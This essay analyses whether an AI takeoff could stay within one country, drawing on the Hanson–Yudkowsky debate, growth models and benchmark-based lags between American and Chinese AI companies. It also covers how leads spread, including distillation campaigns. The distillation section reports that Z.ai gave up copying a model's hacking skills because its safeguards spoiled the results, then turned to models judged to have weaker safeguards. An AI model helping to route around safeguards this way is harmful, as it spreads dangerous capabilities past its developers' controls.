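# AI takeoff at the scale of countries rather than companies

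## What it means for a takeoff to be local to a country

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before, usually because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Writers have mostly disagreed about how fast the rise would be, and about whether one company would leave everyone else behind or the whole world would advance more or less together. A takeoff could also fall between those outcomes, with gains spreading quickly among the companies of one country but taking far longer to reach companies elsewhere. American firms, for example, might stay roughly level with one another while Chinese firms fell far behind, or the reverse. An observer watching only for a single company to pull ahead of all the others would miss this kind of takeoff.

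### The feedback behind a takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would design better machines than humans can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies a more recent term, recursive self-improvement, to a much wider range of cases, from people doing almost all the research with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it. The modest end of that range already exists. In 2026, OpenAI described how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Willison (2026), who follows such tools on his blog, judged that this way of working began to grow quickly inside the company that year.

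Whether the feedback runs away depends on its returns. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work a unit of computing power yields. A common model sets dA/dt = kAʳ, where dA/dt is the speed of improvement, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If r is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In a version that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes from growth economics, r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ is at most 1 and falls when extra researchers duplicate one another's work, while β rises when each new idea is harder to find than the one before. Doubling times therefore get shorter only if λ exceeds β, which is an empirical question. The paper also discusses the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. However large the improvement per trip,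 growth cannot approach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and at some point it will stop shrinking.

Faster growth matters to rivals because it can turn a small delay into a large gap in capability, even if nobody slows down. Suppose a company follows the leader's path three months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead at any moment. If capability starts doubling every month, the same three-month delay makes the leader eight times as capable as the follower.

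### What a lead is made of

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one takes compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them, at least in principle, and can forbid their sale abroad.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Most leading companies keep their best weights on their own servers and sell only the use of the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so competitors at home and abroad can get that model on the day its weights are published.

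A rival without a stronger model's weights can still gain some of that model's skill through distillation. The rival sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model's code and weights stay on the developer's servers throughout.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Many accounts place the steep part of a takeoff around that level because AGI could do AI research, but AI that is good only at research could start the feedback earlier.

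### One project against the whole world

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began the best-known argument about where a takeoff would happen, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway takeoff.

For both Yudkowsky and Hanson, "local" referred to a single project. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, sums up Yudkowsky's position with a quoted passage that predicts "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, and by "foom" he meant an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around". Hanson doubted the whole story, but he described it precisely in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In the extract that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence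 explosion, from Age of Em*, the typical local explosion starts with "a single AI system with a supporting small team", whose resources are "tiny on a global scale".

Hanson opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself and plans to emerge once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this would work, then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team astonished the profession by demonstrating hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a small team loses more than it gains by shutting itself off, because tools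 need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. An AI that rewrites itself is far more recursive than a team of people with better text editors. He also thought that differently designed AIs would find it hard to use one another's improvements, so a leader's gains would not spread to rivals even if it did little to guard them.

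On that last point, developments since then have fit Hanson's view better. Most leading language models now share the same basic design, the transformer, and distillation transfers skills from one company's model to another's. But Yudkowsky also pictured leading projects keeping their research secret, and frontier companies now withhold much of theirs.

How fast a takeoff happens is a separate question from how widely it spreads. A takeoff lasting a few months could be worldwide if everyone had the same tools, and a ten-year one could stay in a single country if nothing crossed its border. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky can sound as if it were only about speed, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it roughly that way, with Hanson expecting something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades with no single moment of change, and Yudkowsky expecting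 a very sudden takeoff.

### Where countries drop out of the argument

In a technical report reprinted in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky came close to the national case but did not pursue it. He asked why, if knowledge breeds more knowledge, the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the next one. His answer was that "knowledge is not contained within the borders of one country". China was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. He contrasted this with early humans, who kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because none of the humans' genetic improvements spread to the chimpanzees.

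The answer depends on conditions of trade and travel that governments can change. Knowledge crossed borders freely enough, relative to the pace of growth, for followers to catch up. If growth were much faster, or borders much harder to cross, the leading country's position would start to look less like Australia's and more like that of the early humans. Yudkowsky also described two extremes, an "extremely local" takeoff inside one project and an "extremely global" one in which many AIs trade improvements freely. He noted that the features of each need not go together, so mixtures are possible. One such mixture is a country whose firms copy from each other but are closed to outsiders.

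Hanson had already listed many of the factors that would decide whether a takeoff is local to a country. He asked why the best firm in a competition sometimes beats the second-best by a little and sometimes by a lot, using lawnmowers and cell phones as examples. He wrote that information leaks and shared technical standards narrow the gap. Large differences in resources widen it, as do legal barriers that stop competitors from sharing information or inputs. A firm may face few such barriers with a competitor in the same city but many with one abroad.

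Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked a related question in *Superintelligence* (2014): how large will the successful project be? He measured size by "how many people's desires would be controlling its design", not by budget or staff. His example was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, whose size depends on which group one counts. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, most of them construction workers and plant operators, while a much smaller group of scientists and engineers did the design. The military controlled the scientists, and the government directed the military and answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

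To judge how far ahead one *project* might get, Bostrom also looked at how long followers had historically needed to catch up. He put the gap between the leader and the nearest follower at very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. All six gaps were between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each state ran or paid for the work, so a project's lead was nearly the same as its country's lead. The distinction matters much more for AI, where several private companies in one country compete for first place.

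### From project to world

Five units nest inside one another. A project is a team with its own compute and line of models. A company may run several projects. A country contains companies under one government and body of law. A bloc is a group of allied countries that coordinate their rules on technology and may share some of it. The world contains all the blocs and the countries that belong to none.

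A company does not always belong clearly to one country. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, and a firm may train its models in data centres abroad. For judging a takeoff, it makes sense to assign a company to the government that can give binding orders to the people who control its weights and compute. Sometimes two governments can, and then it is more useful to treat their countries as a bloc.

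A takeoff is local to the smallest of these units whose members largely keep up with the leader while outsiders do not. If only one company in the leading country is near the frontier, a takeoff local to that company will look the same from abroad as one local to the country. Telling them apart requires at least a second domestic competitor and a measurement of how far it is behind the leader.

### Two lags and a duration

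As a first test, a takeoff is national if the within-country lag is short compared with the takeoff's duration and the cross-border lag is not. The within-country lag is the time the second-best firm in the leading country needs to match the leader. The cross-border lag is the time the best firm outside that country, or outside the leading bloc, needs to do the same. The duration runs from the start of the rapid rise to the point where it levels off.

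Take invented lags of two months within the country and nine months across the border.

| Duration of the takeoff | Within-country lag as a share of it | Cross-border lag as a share of it | Where the takeoff stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200% | 900% | In the leading firm |
| 6 months | 33% | 150% | In the leading country |
| 5 years | 3% | 15% | Nowhere: it spreads worldwide |

In the one-month case, the leader finishes its takeoff a month before its domestic rival reaches the point where the leader began. In the six-month case, the domestic rival starts at month two and is four months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. The best foreign firm starts in month nine, three months after the leader has finished. In the five-year case, the foreign firm's takeoff overlaps with the leader's for 51 months, so its initial delay matters comparatively little. The lags are the same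 in all three cases, so a company's lead in months is not enough to determine whether a takeoff would be local.

There is no sharp line between short and long takeoffs. If a takeoff lasted 18 months with the same lags, the foreign firm would join halfway through, and one could reasonably call it either. The shape of the rise also matters a good deal. Bostrom imagined a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead, so both projects are in the takeoff together for half of it. But if the first nine months are gradual and nearly all the growth comes in the last three, the leader finishes at month 12, and the follower does not reach the steep part until month 15. The six-month lag should therefore be compared with the three months of fast growth rather than the whole year.

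The same correction can turn a national takeoff into a company one. If most of the growth in the six-month case came in its final month, a two-month lag would be enough to shut out the domestic rival as well. With a domestic lag of two months and a foreign lag of nine, the steep part of a national takeoff must last comfortably longer than two months and not much longer than nine. This window is fairly narrow, but it widens as the two lags move apart. The generation time also limits how short a takeoff can be. If each generation of AI takes a month to build and test, a takeoff that needs five generations cannot be over in one month.

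The lags that matter are those during the takeoff, which may differ from estimates made beforehand from public releases. If the leader stops selling access to its best model, rivals can no longer distil from that model's outputs. Theft of the leader's weights could cut a nine-month lag to days if the thief has the compute to run them. Having less compute can also lengthen a lag. In the growth model above, speed of improvement is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is one half, a foreign firm with a quarter of the leader's compute improves half as fast at the same level of capability. If it started nine months late, it would need twelve months for a takeoff that took the leader six, and would finish fifteen months behind unless knowledge from the leading country reached it on the way.

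### Location and power

Where a takeoff happens does not determine who gains power from it. The lags describe who can build and improve the most capable AI at a given time, but not who controls it, profits from it or may use it. In a national takeoff, the government might direct the leading companies, or it might depend on them and have little influence over them. Foreign customers might prosper by renting the resulting systems without being able to build their own, but the supplier could cut off their access.

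A takeoff inside one company could end with the state in charge. Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalise a project on their territory if they believed it was close to a takeoff. A takeoff that began all over the world at once could still leave one country dominant, if that country had most of the factories, energy or weapons that the new AI made more valuable.

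## Measuring the lead of a firm and the lead of a country

Outsiders have to estimate both lags from the models that companies release and those models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Scores don't measure time, so outsiders first put the models on one scale and then estimate how long it takes to progress from the weaker model's level to the stronger one's.

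### Turning points into months

The most convenient scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. It needs many because old models score near zero on the hard ones and new models get nearly full marks on the easy ones. The index estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark at the same time. In its basic form, a model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale is set by convention so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

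Epoch AI converted points to time by fitting a straight line to the scores of models that set a new record on release. The line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year before that. At the recent pace, a gap of G points equals 12G/14 months, so a five-point gap is about 4.3 months. At the older pace, it would be ten months.

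A second method finds the date when the frontier first reached the follower's score, without using the trend line. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 157.3 in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score 133 days earlier, a lag of 4.4 months. The best model in July 2026 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, and dividing that gap by the slope of the trend line also gives 4.4 months.

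The two methods do not always agree so well. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight models and the closed frontier at four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points should take nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Looking back is probably the better way to measure a lag, since it relies on actual dates and does not assume a rate of progress. Still, such estimates are normally uncertain by a few months either way.

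### A five-point lead that lasted eight days

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals 4.3 months of progress. But by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and was roughly level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, treated them as the top two models on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, also had them level on the ECI, with Astra three points behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

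The 4.3 months was an estimate of how long a company at 169 would need to catch up at the usual pace. OpenAI's public model was at 169, but the company already had a successor almost ready. Eight days is therefore the better measure of the within-country lag in this episode, although it depends heavily on launch timing. If OpenAI had launched ten days earlier, Anthropic would have had to catch up.

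The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's trend predicted about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the very top of the range. In the September data, the range for an individual model was often five or six points wide, about as wide as the lead. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method that gives the odds that one model is more capable than another, which is more useful than two overlapping ranges for judging whether there is a lead at all. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 percent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

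A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong gave six models, including the two leading ones, real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How long records stand

One week in November is weak evidence for a typical lag, so the table covers a longer period. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, ten models set a new record between September 2024 and February 2026. The table shows how many days passed before a different American company matched each one, and how many before a Chinese company did.

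| Record-setting model | Released | Score | Days until another American company matched it | Days until a Chinese company matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | 165 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 104 | 220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 16 | 116 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 216 | 286 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 147.5 | 161 | 231 |
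| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 103 | 243 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 42 | 182 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 23 | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 126 | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 112 | 161 |

The median is 108 days for the American companies and 200 days for the Chinese ones. The first row is an exception, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and overtook o1-mini five weeks before any American competitor of OpenAI did, which made DeepSeek the second-best AI company in the world by this measure for those five weeks.

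Small differences in score can change these counts a lot. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 fell 0.15 points short of o3, which adds more than four months to the American count in that row. If a score within half a point counts as a match, the American median drops to 77 days and the Chinese median doesn't change. The difference between the two lags therefore looks more reliable than either number.

The leader's American rivals lag it by three and a half months and Chinese companies by six and a half, so a takeoff would be national only if the length of its steep phase fell within a narrow range. A steep phase of two months would shut out the American rivals too, while Chinese companies would take part in most of one that lasted two years.

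### Chinese models in late 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the look-back method with another scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, he compared the day its weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. On 3 December 2026, the closed leader was Fable 5.2, with 368. The leading open-weight model was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

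Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The other 29 days passed before Raschka measured the lag. A follower's lag grows by a day each day until its next release and then drops, so anyone quoting a lag should give the date. This also explains why look-back lags at release tend to be shorter than the counts in the table above. They are measured when the follower is closest, while the table's counts also include the wait for a model good enough to match the record.

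The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI limited to cyber tests. The top-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests of hacking ability, put the open-weight lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese model, did about as well on three new ranges as Mythos, an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so this lag is about four months. Neither model finished the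 hardest range, and harder tests might show a gap between them.

The ranking of American companies can also depend on which subject is tested. GPT-6 Astra led the overall ECI by two points when it came out, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it three points behind Fable 5.1 on software. Since a takeoff would depend on AI research, a lead in software engineering probably matters more than a lead in mathematics or law.

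### Where the estimates go wrong

The easiest mistake is to mix scales, or versions of one scale. In September 2026, many comparisons showed Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on a leading independent index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) traced those scores to an outdated version of the index and found the models tied at 53 on the current one. ECI scores also shift, and Astra's rose from 166 at entry to 169 by November. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the open-weight gap at 7 points and compared it to the step from o3 to GPT-5, but that step is only 3 points in the September data.

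A model's rank also depends on which abilities an index measures. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, but describes it as poor at software engineering. The same model is level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI and behind it on Artificial Analysis.

Some scales don't account for when models were released. The research firm SemiAnalysis set the best result of each era to 100 and averaged four benchmarks, which gave GPT-4o 95.5 and DeepSeek V3 94.1. The scores are close even though the models came out seven months apart.

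A subtler error is to treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and America. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of task each model can finish half the time. It found that open-weight models lagged by about 4.4 months. Because the task length of closed models doubles every five and a half months, this meant they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. A Tom's Hardware headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, turned this into a gap between China's open-weight models and the American frontier. That substitution is reasonable while the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American, but not when a Chinese company keeps its strongest model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, or sells access before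 publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In both cases the open-weight figure makes China look further behind than it is.

Benchmark tuning, by contrast, can make a lead look smaller than it is. A company can train on material that resembles a public test, or on the test itself, and raise its score without improving the model much at anything else. *How far behind are open models?* tested for this using 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Tuning is a natural explanation, though the private tests may also cover skills that open models lack for other reasons. Either way, a lag of three or four months on a mostly public index could be twice as long on unfamiliar work.

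Distillation can similarly make a follower look more capable than it is. A distilled model will do best on the kinds of questions its developer asked the leader's model, and benchmark questions are an obvious choice. The resulting skill may be real, but the score measures what the company can do with access to the leader's model, and is much less informative about how it would do alone.

Companies also have models that nobody outside has seen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 was already helping the company's engineers with otherwise infeasible software migrations before it went on sale. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached his scores earlier in private. The internal model is what matters for a takeoff, because it does the research. American and Chinese companies both have such models, and public data cannot show which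 side holds back more.

Published estimates of the Chinese lag run from about two months, for one model on its release day, to ten months, for open models on private tests. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range for general capability at the end of 2026. A single estimate should probably be near the top of that range, since tuning and distillation both make the follower look closer than it is.

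### Whose lead is it?

So far the American lead has meant the lead of the best American company. If the country as a whole were ahead, the other large American developers should also be ahead of the best Chinese one. The best score of each leading company in Epoch AI's data shows that most of them were not ahead at the start of September 2026.

| Company | Country | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
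| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

The six companies below the top two alternate between Chinese and American. Their scores are within about two points of each other, less than the uncertainty in a single score, so their exact order means little. The drop from OpenAI to Moonshot is larger, at 4.4 points, and separates the top two from all other companies, American and foreign. Other American developers are further back, with Thinking Machines at about 150 and Nvidia at 143. Meta and xAI had apparently not learned whatever Anthropic and OpenAI knew any sooner than Alibaba and DeepSeek had.

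Google moved up in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 and tied Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also reached Fable 5.1's level on the Artificial Analysis scale, so it is hard to say how far ahead of Moonshot Google was that autumn.

There is still a case for calling the lead national. Every model to set an overall ECI record since GPT-4 in March 2023 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no Chinese company has held first place. The shorter American lag in the table of records is also real, and it comes from those three companies overtaking one another. But with only three companies, scores alone cannot show whether their success owes more to being in the United States or to early starts, money and particular people.

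At the end of 2026, the lead belongs to two or three companies in the same country. If a takeoff stayed among them, China would see it as a national one, and every frontier developer would be under one government's jurisdiction. To an American company outside the group, such as Meta, it would look much like a takeoff in another country. The national lead is also more fragile than it sounds, because if two of the three companies fell back, it would be only one company's lead, despite all the other American developers and their computing power.

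### The same delay at ten times the pace

Suppose AI research sped up tenfold, so that the frontier rose 140 points a year instead of 14. A company three months behind, which is a good performance by today's standards, would then trail by 35 points, or thirty months of progress at the earlier pace. That is about the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Even the eight days between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would amount to three points.

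Faster progress also shortens the time that a given lead in points represents. At 140 points a year, a rival needs 13 days to make up five points, but an analyst still dividing by 14 would report more than four months. This may already have a small effect. The record rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year. Some of that rise is revision, since Fable 5.1's score went from 164 to 166 over the same period, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. But if the faster pace is real, Anthropic's five-point lead was closer to two months than four.

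An observer should therefore track the gap in points and the lag in months separately. If the gap widens while the lag stays the same, everyone is speeding up along the same path, but if the lag lengthens, the followers are no longer keeping pace. A national takeoff would show up as a lengthening lag for Chinese companies while the leading American ones kept matching each other within weeks or a few months.

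## How a lead spreads between firms and what slows it at a border

American companies have typically matched a competitor's new record in about half the time that Chinese companies needed. Whatever helps followers catch up either reaches American companies sooner or works better once they have it. A national takeoff requires the channels that spread a lead to be more open between domestic firms than across the border. If they were equally open to everyone, the takeoff would tend to be global, and if they were equally closed, it would stay inside the leading firm.

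### Staff who change employer

Much of a frontier company's knowledge is in its researchers' heads, such as which experiments failed and what a healthy training run looks like halfway through. Researchers who change jobs cannot legally take documents, but they do take this knowledge with them. California, where most American frontier companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can move quickly.

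The venture capital firm SignalFire tracked engineers' moves between AI companies in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic kept 80 percent of its hires for two years, and OpenAI kept 67 percent.

Hiring a rival's researchers does not close a gap by itself. In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI lab. A year later Meta's best model was still seven points behind Anthropic's on the ECI, or about six months of progress at the usual pace.

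People also move between countries. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But moving a family across the Pacific is a much bigger decision than changing offices in San Francisco, and the Chinese government has been making it harder to leave China. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In September it told some executives that their spouses and children also need permission, even for short trips. It had already forced Meta to undo its two-billion-dollar purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that, under rules in force since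 15 September, officials may also stop people from leaving if they are suspected of breaking technology-trade rules in ways that threaten "industrial or technological security".

These limits keep knowledge in China, but most of what a Chinese company needs to catch up is in California. They would matter far more if China led. For now they may lengthen China's lag, because a Chinese researcher at an American company has to consider that they might not be able to leave again if they go home. But China depends less on returning researchers than one might expect. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

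Of all the ways in which knowledge spreads, job moves probably favour domestic rivals the most.

### Chips and data centres

Frontier AI companies buy from the same few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. When Nvidia releases a better chip, every permitted customer can order it. Competitors even rent computing power from each other. In 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a compute deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

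A supplier that rents computing hardware to an AI company does not learn the company's training methods, so shared suppliers even out resources but not knowledge. They still stop a domestic leader from pulling away through hardware alone. American export controls disrupt this supply abroad, which may limit how often Chinese companies can release models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in November 2026 that Moonshot might lengthen the time between major models from about six months to twelve or more.

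Longer intervals between releases would add a good deal to the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If Moonshot always released 64 days behind the frontier, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its average lag would be about 155 days with six months between releases and about 247 days with twelve.

### Papers and products

A published paper reaches Beijing and San Francisco on the same day. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and described how it had trained the model to reason. A group at Berkeley soon reproduced the effect in a small model for about 30 dollars. Research published in the United States reaches China just as freely, and the leading American companies now keep their best methods from each other as well as from China. Published research therefore cannot explain much of the difference between the lag among American companies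 and the lag between the United States and China.

Rivals learn less from products, but they can still see what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning models without publishing how it trained them, and it hid their raw reasoning from users. But it did announce that the improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and that scores rose when the model thought for longer. Competitors everywhere then knew what to try, and DeepSeek was the first to surpass o1-mini, one of those OpenAI models.

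### Distillation

Distillation uses an AI product's outputs to train another model, called the student. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before answering, because the student can learn the method from them as well as the result. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured the difference using Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on its full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 71.8 percent when trained on summaries of the reasoning.

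In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* reported much larger numbers. It named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
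|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax, which set up a shell company to sell access to American models. Anthropic believes MiniMax also set it up to collect customers' conversations with those models.

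Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept copies. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the allegation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants the American government to act against them. But InternetUA reports that the Chinese internet regulator has been checking DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they forwarded users' requests, so Americans are not the only ones who take the charge seriously.

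Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but this is a weak barrier. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market whose operators register accounts in bulk, forge identity documents and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Chinese customers pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because the resellers also sell logs of customers' conversations to model developers. Most customers are ordinary users, including professors and programmers, so the market would exist even without distillation.

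Distillation can start very soon after a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Training a student model on the answers then takes weeks or months, but it would take an American company just as long. An American company also has more to lose, because its competitor can sue it in a local court. Distillation may therefore be one of the few ways a lead spreads more easily across the border than within it.

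It is harder to say how much of China's position depends on distillation. Anthropic attributes these developers' rapid progress "in significant part" to it. ByteDance offers a partial comparison. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. That suggests the company expected distillation to speed up its work, but there is no good estimate of how many months it saves.

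There is better evidence on what stops distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, which was on general sale, but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's top model because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. So how fast a country loses its lead through distillation depends on its least protected frontier model. A company that guards its own model well protects only its lead over the next American company.

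### Tighter rules on outputs

The contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. *How to catch a distilled model* points out that no specific law prohibits distillation. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can count as theft if nobody owns the copyright in what an AI writes. A contract is of limited use against a company in another country that signed up under a false name.

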